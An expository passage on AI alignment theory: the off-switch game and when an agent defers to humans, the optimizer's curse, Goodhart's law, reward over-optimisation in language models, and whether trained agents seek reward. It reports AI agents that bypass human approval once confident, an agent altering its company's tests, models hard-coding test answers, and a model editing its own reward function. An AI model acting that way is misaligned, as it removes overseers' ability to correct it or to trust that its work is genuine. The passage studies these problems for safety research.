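Even an agent with a correct model has less reason to wait as it learns more. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the manager wants the subscription cancelled, and she makes mistakes 10% of the time. Waiting for her answer is worth 7.9 and cancelling immediately is worth 7, so the assistant waits. If it reads her old emails and becomes 99% sure, cancelling immediately is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth about 8.9, so it cancels without asking.

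In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Asking also takes time. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if asking for human feedback does not itself reduce the payoff. When the assistant is 99% sure, consulting even a manager who never makes mistakes raises the expected payoff only from 9.7 to 9.9, so the assistant will not ask if the delay would lower the payoff by more than 0.2.

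The *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a debate about whether this behaviour is a feature, as Milli and colleagues thought, or a bug, as Carey thought. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with correct beliefs does at least as well on average by departing from the human's orders as by following them. But a robot with a faulty model can be just as confident as one with a sound model, and the human may be unable to tell which she has, so the proof gives her little reassurance when her robot disobeys.

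### When each side knows something different

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases in which the human does not know everything the AI knows. In one example, a woman asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code written for one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

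| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best they can do without communicating is for the AI to run the older code without asking and ask only about the newer code, which gives (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI therefore sometimes acts without asking her, even though they share a goal and she makes no mistakes.

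Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. It would be natural to infer that an AI defers more when the human knows more, but they give a counterexample with three versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
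| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask. She refuses on either form of version 1, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She can then infer from the question that the code is B, and she refuses only on version 1.0. The average payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6, or about 1.33. If the AI asked about both types, she would not know which one it had, and the average would be about 1.17.

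This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about how much utility a decision-maker can expect. In this example, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues prove a version for two players, in which giving either player better information never lowers the payoff of their best joint plan, though the AI may ask less often under that plan. Good also assumed a single decision-maker who uses all her evidence. A human who ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to ask is not using all her evidence, and Garber and colleagues show that she can end up with a lower payoff after learning more.

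If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer to her without loss. But a limited channel may not help. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which allowing the AI one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues argue that people may have reason to object to an AI that bypasses them even when this gives them a higher payoff, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, including things that are hard to express in one. They leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

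### Rewarding deference directly

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for deferring to the human, regardless of how useful the human's answer is. The agent receives separate scores for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The scores are weighted in that order, from highest to lowest, with gaps large enough that success at the task cannot make up for bypassing the human. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the partially observable game, such an agent always waits, regardless of how much the agent and the human each know.

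In the file example, suppose waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, and this score has a weight of 24 while the task payoff has a weight of 1. The agent loses 48 points by bypassing the human and can gain at most 10, so it waits even when it has the older code. This alone would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. But Nayebi's agent can also send messages. If it truthfully reports which code it has, the human can decide with full information, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

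The proposal answers Garber and colleagues' result, but Carey's objection still applies, because a sign error in the score for waiting would make the agent avoid human approval. However, Nayebi proves that in a single round, small errors in the scores or in the agent's planning allow only a correspondingly small probability of failure.

His theorem for longer tasks is of limited use because it applies only to agents that discount future rewards steeply. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate and M is the sum of the weights after multiplying the task's weight by its largest possible payoff. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, which makes it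 unsuitable for most tasks that need planning.

Nayebi offers proofs and suggests ways to compute each score for a language model, but he has not trained such a system. He points out that the methods developers commonly use to train today's assistants, based on human preferences or written principles, combine obedience, honesty and usefulness into a single learned score. No developer appears to have publicly described training a deployed model to play an assistance game or to follow Nayebi's ranked scores. An assistant may ask for permission because its training or instructions encouraged it to, without estimating what the answer is worth.

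The theorem about free information also applies to an AI agent that is uncertain about its own objective, if we count people's preferences among the facts it can learn. Whether this leads the agent to accept shutdown depends on how accurately it models those people, how much it still has to learn from them, and how reliably they can judge its proposals.

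## The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will usually pick one it has overestimated, even if its estimates are too high as often as they are too low. Its errors therefore don't cancel out over many decisions. Bidders at auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often someone who overestimated the item's value.

### The winner's curse

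Suppose ten oil companies bid for the right to drill in a stretch of seabed. The oil is worth $50 million to whichever company gets it, but each company has to estimate this value. The estimates are correct on average and have a standard deviation of $10 million. If every company bids its estimate, the one with the highest estimate wins. The highest of ten such estimates is on average about 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the winner pays about $65.4 million and loses $15.4 million.

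This is the winner's curse, which Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell described in a petroleum journal in 1971. A company's estimate is unbiased before the auction, but it is biased upwards when the company wins, which is the only time it pays. A sensible bidder therefore assumes that its estimate is the highest and bids less. Here all ten companies would have to bid $15.4 million below their estimates for the winner to break even on average, and with more rivals they would have to bid even lower.

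### One decision-maker with many estimates

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a single decision-maker who compares several options has the same problem. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0. The estimates are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which is positive seven times in eight and averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Since every option is worth 0, the average disappointment is also about 0.85.

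For n worthless options, the expected disappointment is:

E[max] = ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the normal probability density at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that an estimate is below x. The formula multiplies each value x by the density for one of the n estimates being x while the other n − 1 are lower. It gives these results:

| Number of options | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
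| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

An agent that considers more plans will therefore overestimate the value of its chosen plan by more, although each tenfold increase in the number of plans adds less to the error than the one before.

The curse is weaker when one option is much better than the rest, because that option will often win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler simulated choices among three options with various gaps between their true values. When the options are equal, the expected disappointment is 0.85. With a gap of one standard deviation, it falls to 0.54. With a gap of two, it is still 0.21, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time. The original paper reported 0.22 and 0.05 for these two gaps because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's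 Curse"*.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the option's true value before anyone estimates it. Suppose the true values of a group of options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ. By Bayes' theorem, an option with estimate V has an expected true value of:

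m + (τ²/(τ² + σ²)) × (V − m)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves every estimate towards the prior mean. Suppose there are 100 options, m is 0, and τ and σ are both 1. The highest estimate averages 3.55, but shrinkage halves it to 1.77, which is also the average true value of the chosen option. Shrinkage removes the average disappointment because each shrunken estimate equals the average true value of options with the same original estimate. The agent chooses using only the estimates, so once we know those, its choice gives us no more information about the chosen option's value.

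If all the errors have the same standard deviation, shrinkage lowers the agent's expectations without changing its choice. It can change the choice if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose m is 0 and τ is 2. A plan with an estimate of 5 and an error standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 4, while a plan with an estimate of 8 and an error standard deviation of 3 shrinks to about 2.5. The first plan is therefore better, although its original estimate was lower.

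This works only if the prior is right. If the agent in the example with 100 options assumes that τ is 3 when it is 1, it shrinks its highest estimate only to 3.19 on average, which is still 1.42 above the option's true value. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a paper on choosing between versions of online services, warns that a wrong prior may be especially harmful when people report only the winning option. It proposes adjusting the amount of shrinkage separately for each experiment.

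### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse affects an agent that estimates the right quantity with some error, while Goodhart's law concerns an agent that pursues a proxy for that quantity. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

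A proxy can fail in several ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In **regressional** Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error in the proxy, as in the optimizer's curse. Suppose a developer trains 100 equally capable versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest test score. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the winner will look about 2.5 points better than it is. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

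In **extremal** Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range where people observed its relationship to the goal, and the relationship may not hold there. For example, a reward model trained on answers of ordinary length may learn that longer answers are better. A model optimised against it could then write 5,000 words in reply to a simple question.

In **causal** Goodhart effects, the optimiser's own actions can change the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of building so many windmills that they slow the wind. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a simulation of an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already consumed. The measure used to compare versions of the algorithm underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions,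 measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measured score (61,099) had a true score of 986. The highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems.

**Adversarial.** Someone else, with different goals, may exploit the proxy. For example, people who post false medical cures benefit from algorithms that promote whatever holds users' attention. An AI agent can also do this to its developers, like the payroll agent that altered the company's tests. (Agents may also shift effort towards the tasks that their principals measure, a problem that economists study in the theory of contracts.)

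Shrinkage deals only with the regressional mechanism, because it assumes the agent knows how large the errors usually are. The other three mechanisms produce errors that were rare or absent when people checked the proxy.

### When the goal itself is wrong

Yudkowsky combined the two ideas under the name Goodhart's curse. A capable agent that maximises a proxy will tend to find the options where the proxy most exceeds what people really value. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to defeat its designers, because those options have high scores. The more options it can search, the more likely it is to find errors in the proxy, including ones too rare for its designers to have noticed.

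Suppose a hospital wants its patients to recover, and tells an AI system to choose the treatments that will get the highest scores on a satisfaction survey. At first the system guesses how patients will score each treatment, and shrinkage corrects its most optimistic guesses. As it collects more surveys, its estimates become more accurate and need less correction. If heavily sedated patients give the highest scores, the system will eventually learn this with certainty. The only remaining error is treating a high score as a recovery. The survey data can't reveal this error, so the system has no reason to lower its estimate.

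The hospital could instead tell the system that the surveys are only evidence about recovery. Yudkowsky answers that the designers must then specify how to infer recovery from the evidence, and that the system will exploit any mistake in that specification. The designers could also make the system avoid treatments it is uncertain about. This would protect patients while the system knows little, but the protection disappears as the system learns, for the same reason that an agent in the off-switch game eventually stops deferring.

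This argument shows why more data cannot repair a misspecified goal, but not how much harm the misspecification will do. A hospital that treats more patients successfully may also get better survey scores, and the treatment with the best score may still be a good one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, and mentioned a simple case in which maximising the proxy remains the best strategy. Later mathematical work has identified some of the conditions.

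### Normal errors

Suppose a proxy M is the sum of the goal G and an error X:

M = G + X

In the simple case, G and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances a and b. For a given proxy value m, the probability density of each goal value g is proportional to:

exp(−g²/(2a) − (m − g)²/(2b))

This is itself a normal distribution in g, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives g/a = (m − g)/b, and therefore:

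E[G | M = m] = (a/(a + b)) × m

This is the shrinkage formula with a prior mean of 0. If the goal and the error have equal variance, the expected goal is half the proxy score. If the error's standard deviation is three times the goal's, the expected goal is only a tenth of the proxy score. In both cases, the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy, without limit. An agent that takes a high proxy score at face value will overestimate how well it will do, but its best choice is still the option with the highest proxy score.

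### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if extreme errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, if an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 20 once in 8,000 cases. If the goal follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it exceeds 20 less than once in 10⁸⁸ cases. Almost every option with a proxy value above 20 therefore has that value because of a large error. If the errors are independent of the goal, such options are no better on average than options chosen at random.

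When true value and error are independent and normally distributed, an extreme total usually comes from both. If each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the joint density is proportional to exp(−25) when both are 5, compared with exp(−50) when one is 10 and the other is 0. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, an extreme total is far more likely to come from one extreme error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify the outcomes by the correlation between proxy and goal among the options with the highest proxy values. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to about zero, so further optimisation is useless. In the strong form it becomes negative and further optimisation is harmful. They proved results for several combinations of goal and independent error:

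| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |

A power-law error exceeds x with a probability proportional to some negative power of x. Such errors can make the correlation between proxy and goal values negative among options above a threshold. Suppose again that errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, and that we keep only options with a proxy value of at least 3. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 3. Errors that large average 4.5, so its average proxy value is 4.5 if we keep it. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 2. Errors that large average 3, so its average proxy value is 4 if we keep it. Among the options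 we keep, the worse ones therefore have higher proxy values on average.

A proxy that looks reliable overall may not be safe to optimise hard. When errors are heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between the proxy and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits do not apply if the errors are normally distributed. They also do not apply if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, in which case the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the extremes.

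### Penalties for changing the model

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually try to limit over-optimisation by penalising departures from the original model's behaviour. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the probability that the new model produces answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the original model does. Training maximises E[M] − β × D(P‖Q), where M is the reward, D(P‖Q) measures how far the new model has diverged from the original, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalised. The reward model learned from answers like the original model's, so it should be more reliable when the new model's answers are similar to those.

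Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that limiting a new model's KL divergence from the original can fail completely. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a new model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a model's answers are hardly better than the original's.

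For example, suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion answers. If a new model produces these answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.15. A model that gets rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If the probability of a reward above t were e⁻ᵗ, however, answers that good would be so rare in the original model that gaining 10 this way would require a divergence of almost 10. The penalty would then discourage the model from pursuing extreme rewards.

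Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

They tested two openly available reward models to see which case applied. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. If the language model produced the best of these 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35, whereas the catastrophic case requires a large rise at a small divergence. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Even if a catastrophic model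 exists, the theorem does not show that training would find it.

Developers could rule out heavy tails by setting upper and lower limits on the reward, but the limited reward would be a new proxy with its own errors. For example, a trading program would have no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both earned the lowest possible reward.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Real errors often violate the assumption of independence. For example, a persuasive falsehood may get a high score because it is false in a way that people like. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero at every value of the goal but has a heavier tail at worse values. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

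Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more generally. If the goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c, and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal among options with a proxy above a high threshold m is approximately:

((a + c)/(a + b + 2c)) × m

With c = 0 this gives the earlier fraction. If a is 4 and b is 1, the fraction is 0.8 when the error is independent, about 0.71 when c is 1, and 1 when c is −1. A negative covariance helps here because the proxy then understates good options. In every such case the goal continues to rise while its correlation with the proxy among the selected options falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

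Light tails alone do not make a proxy safe, because the fraction can be negative when the goal varies less than the error. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point on the proxy lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other main case, the goal is never below zero and the error has a power-law tail, with the largest errors where the goal is close to zero. Selecting for the proxy then drives the average goal towards zero, its minimum. They reserve the word "strong" for this result. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because very high proxy values are then harder to reach and occur mainly where the goal is especially low. Assessing a proxy therefore requires knowing which options produce the large errors as well as how common those errors are.

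### Choosing the best of many answers

In 2022, Leo Gao, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman measured over-optimisation in language models. They used a fixed reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against the smaller models, the score from the fixed model rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in these experiments depended on true quality, because light-tailed, independent errors would not have produced the fall.

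The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer is the same decision as in Smith and Winkler's example, except that the reward model makes the estimates.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed how true quality changes with n. They replace each score with its percentile u among the original model's answers. The percentile of the best of n answers has a density of n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true quality is:

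f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

Here r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model ranks answers perfectly except that the top tenth are worthless, so that r(u) = u up to 0.9 and 0 above it. The formula then gives f(n) = (n/(n + 1)) × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹:

| Answers sampled | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
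| 50 | 0.005 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of three answers improves on taking a single answer, because worthless answers that score highly are rare. Among 50 answers, at least one of these almost always appears and gets the highest score.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for any bounded true quality, the curve has at most one turning point. They call the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is most useful for finding the best n, because a rising curve that starts to fall never recovers. A developer who can check the true quality of a sample of answers can therefore locate the peak. Khalaf and colleagues also recommend choosing answers at random, with a probability that increases with the score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring answer.

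In one experiment, they collected 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the reward model wrong about only the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, the softer rule gave a true reward about 10% higher than always choosing the top-scoring answer. They then trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some of these models produced the rise and fall. The scores from others conflicted so consistently with the larger model's that ignoring them and using the original language model's answers worked best.

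### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A developer who cannot measure true quality needs another way to recognise unreliable scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. This network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so the size of its error indicates how much the answer differs from typical ones. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and chooses the answer with the highest result.

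They tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to three sets of questions with known solutions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. The second network saw only answers to GSM8K problems in training. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct with 512 samples per question, and in brackets the highest percentage at any number of samples:

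| How the program chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Smallest penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell almost eight points from its peak on GSM8K and collapsed on BigBench-Hard. The penalty prevented most of the drop on GSM8K but only about half of the drop on BigBench-Hard.

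Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best on the two unfamiliar sets. This supports the explanation that the reward model was failing on unusual answers, but it also means this reward model was a poor guide outside GSM8K. The penalty might be less necessary with a stronger one. The method would also reject correct answers that are unusual, which is a serious drawback when people want an AI system to find solutions they haven't thought of.

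The penalty resembles shrinkage, since it lowers the scores that are most likely to be wrong. It has a similar weakness, because it doesn't correct errors that the reward model makes on typical answers. If people consistently prefer flattering answers, a reward model trained on their preferences will give flattery high scores, and the second network will not flag it as unfamiliar.

The optimizer's curse applies unchanged to AI agents. Any agent that picks the option with the highest of several imperfect estimates should expect that option to turn out worse than estimated, and the expected shortfall is larger for a machine comparing millions of options than for a person comparing three. Goodhart's law, if taken to predict that optimising a proxy harder will eventually damage the goal, applies only under certain conditions. Anyone who makes that prediction about an AI system has to show that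 the proxy's largest errors are common enough, or concentrated enough among bad options, to outweigh the real improvements the system would find. A developer who relies on a proxy has to show that the errors don't outweigh the improvements among the options the system can reach, and a high correlation between proxy and goal on ordinary examples is not enough to show this.

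## Reinforcement in psychology and in machine learning

A reward model's errors matter because training strengthens whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly. Psychologists studied this process in animals long before anyone used it to train computers, and computer scientists adopted their vocabulary and some of their mathematics. A reward can change an agent's behaviour without the agent wanting the reward, although the shared vocabulary makes it easy to assume that an AI system trained with rewards wants them, as a hungry dog wants a biscuit.

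### From puzzle boxes to prediction errors

In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a pedal. A cat would scratch and push at everything until it happened to open the door and reach the food outside. Over many trials it escaped faster, but the improvement was usually gradual, which suggested that it had not understood the latch. Thorndike concluded that when satisfaction follows a response, the animal becomes more likely to repeat that response in the same situation. He called this the law of effect.

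From the 1930s, B. F. Skinner studied the same process in chambers where a rat could press a lever for food, and called it operant conditioning. He dropped Thorndike's reference to satisfaction and defined a reinforcer as any event that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, so an experimenter can apply the definition without knowing whether the rat enjoys the food.

Reinforcement can also strengthen behaviour that did nothing to produce the reward. In 1948, Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Most developed odd habits, such as turning in circles, and Skinner thought these were things they had happened to be doing when the food arrived. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes something similar in ChatGPT. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned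 goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used those models' answers to train other models, which spread the habit.

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula for classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts an event. For example, a rat may learn that a noise comes before a shock. The formula is:

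ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the strength of the association between signal i and the event, and ΔVᵢ is its change after one trial. λ is the greatest strength the event can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all signals present. αᵢ and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on how noticeable the signal and the event are, respectively. The term in brackets measures surprise, the difference between what happened and what the signals led the animal to expect.

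Suppose λ is 1 and αβ is 0.3. The noise's strength rises from 0 to 0.3 on the first trial and 0.51 on the second, and after ten trials it is 0.97. If the experimenter then adds an equally noticeable light, the two signals share the remaining 0.03, so the light never gets above about 0.014. If both signals had been present from the start, each would have reached 0.5. This explains blocking, an effect Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the late 1960s. Rats that already feared a noise barely learned to fear a light that he added later, although a shock followed it every time.

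The Rescorla–Wagner rule makes one correction per trial, once the outcome is known. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which makes a correction at every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the program's prediction of its total future reward from state s, r is the reward it gets on moving to state s′, γ is the discount rate, and α sets the size of the correction. The program corrects each prediction using the immediate reward plus its own next prediction, so it does not have to wait for the final outcome. A chess program can therefore lower its evaluation of a position as soon as the opponent's reply makes its prospects look worse.

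Error correction is the part of the mathematics that carried over. A learner changes its prediction by a fraction of the difference between that prediction and what happened. The formula does not require the learner to feel hunger or pleasure.

### What a policy gradient reinforces

Developers usually train language models on rewards with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The basic formula is:

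∇J = E[(R − b) × ∇log π(a|s)]

J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to change the network's weights to increase J. π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, often an estimate of the average reward. Training makes an action more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The formula is a mathematical version of the law of effect, with R − b as the surprise. R serves only to change the weights, unlike wages under a contract.

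Suppose a cleaning robot can put rubbish in the bin, for a reward of 1, or press its trainer's reward button, for a reward of 10. Let q be the probability that it presses the button, η the size of each training step, and 0 the baseline. Binning the rubbish changes the log-odds of pressing by −ηq, and pressing changes them by 10η(1 − q). The average change is 9ηq(1 − q):

| Probability of pressing | Average change in log-odds | Average number of attempts up to the first press |
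|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.25η | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.089η | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000009η | 1,000,000 |

Training strengthens only actions that the robot takes. If the robot starts with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button on each attempt and the trainer stops after 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that it has never pressed the button, so pressing has never been reinforced. However, training raises the probability of pressing on average whenever that probability is between 0 and 1, so a robot that practised for long enough would end up pressing the button.

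### Wireheading

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in certain areas, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, although they got nothing else for it. In later experiments, some rats pressed thousands of times an hour, and some hungry rats chose the current over food.

In AI research, wireheading means a system taking control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. The older worry was that any sufficiently capable system trained with rewards would do this, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking the signal away. The worry is justified for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as choosing whichever actions it expects to bring the most reward. AIXI would take control of the signal if it could. But a trained network does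 whatever its training has made likely, which is not necessarily to maximise reward.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a self-improving system would protect itself from wireheading if its goals concerned the outside world, because it could foresee that it would stop pursuing those goals once it controlled its reward signal.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

Alexander Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems described earlier, took this argument further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reinforcement learning will probably not produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting reward.

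His reason is that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. When the cleaning robot earns a reward, its network has been processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. The robot may later discover that pressing the button causes these changes, but its training has given it no reason to want them. If it wants clean floors, it will foresee that pressing the button could make it stop cleaning.

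Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in training, for example, agents that seek red things are also selected. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people do not pursue it as their main goal.

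Turner acknowledges theorems that guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward. But some require the agent to explore every action, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment.

Critics of the essay argued that once an agent understands its situation, it will tend to score better by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that limited exploration could explain why an agent learned to want completed tasks instead of reward, but only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that when people supply the rewards, an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what will please them. Steven Byrnes, another alignment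 researcher, replied that the result also depends on the training method and on what the agent learns first. An agent that already wants to complete tasks may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

The critics are more persuasive about these small mismatches than about the reward button. An agent may never come across such a button, but if people often prefer a confident answer to a correct one, an agent that knows this can get more reward in thousands of ordinary tasks.

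Training can also produce an agent that responds to changes in reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and only the left one pays. A simple network learns to choose left, and will keep doing so forever if the operator stops the training and makes the right machine pay instead. A recurrent network carries information from one choice to the next. If it sees its past rewards and the paying machine changes during training, it can learn to switch after a few failures, and it will still do this once training has stopped. Language-model agents do not usually see their rewards, but they can often see what will determine those rewards, such as a file of tests.

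Turner later gave up one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after training had given it other goals. Language models learn about reward during pretraining, and their pretraining data also includes many descriptions of AI systems that seek it. So when training with rewards begins, the probability of a reward-seeking action may already be far higher than one in a million.

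As evidence of reward hacking accumulated, people asked Turner whether it had refuted him. He replied that the term covers both increasing the reward signal for its own sake, which his essay was about, and specification gaming. Anthropic defines specification gaming as satisfying the letter of the training but not its spirit, as when a model writes the expected test answers into its code. Turner said that nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming. Anthropic tried to lead a model by stages from minor gaming to editing its own reward function, but the model made that edit in well under 1% of trials. Turner now thinks direct reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from standard training.

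Turner is right that gaming a test does not show that an agent wants reward. But an agent might do whatever it believes will score well, without tampering with the reward signal, even when it knows that its developers want something else. This behavior would be dangerous too, and it is easier to test for.

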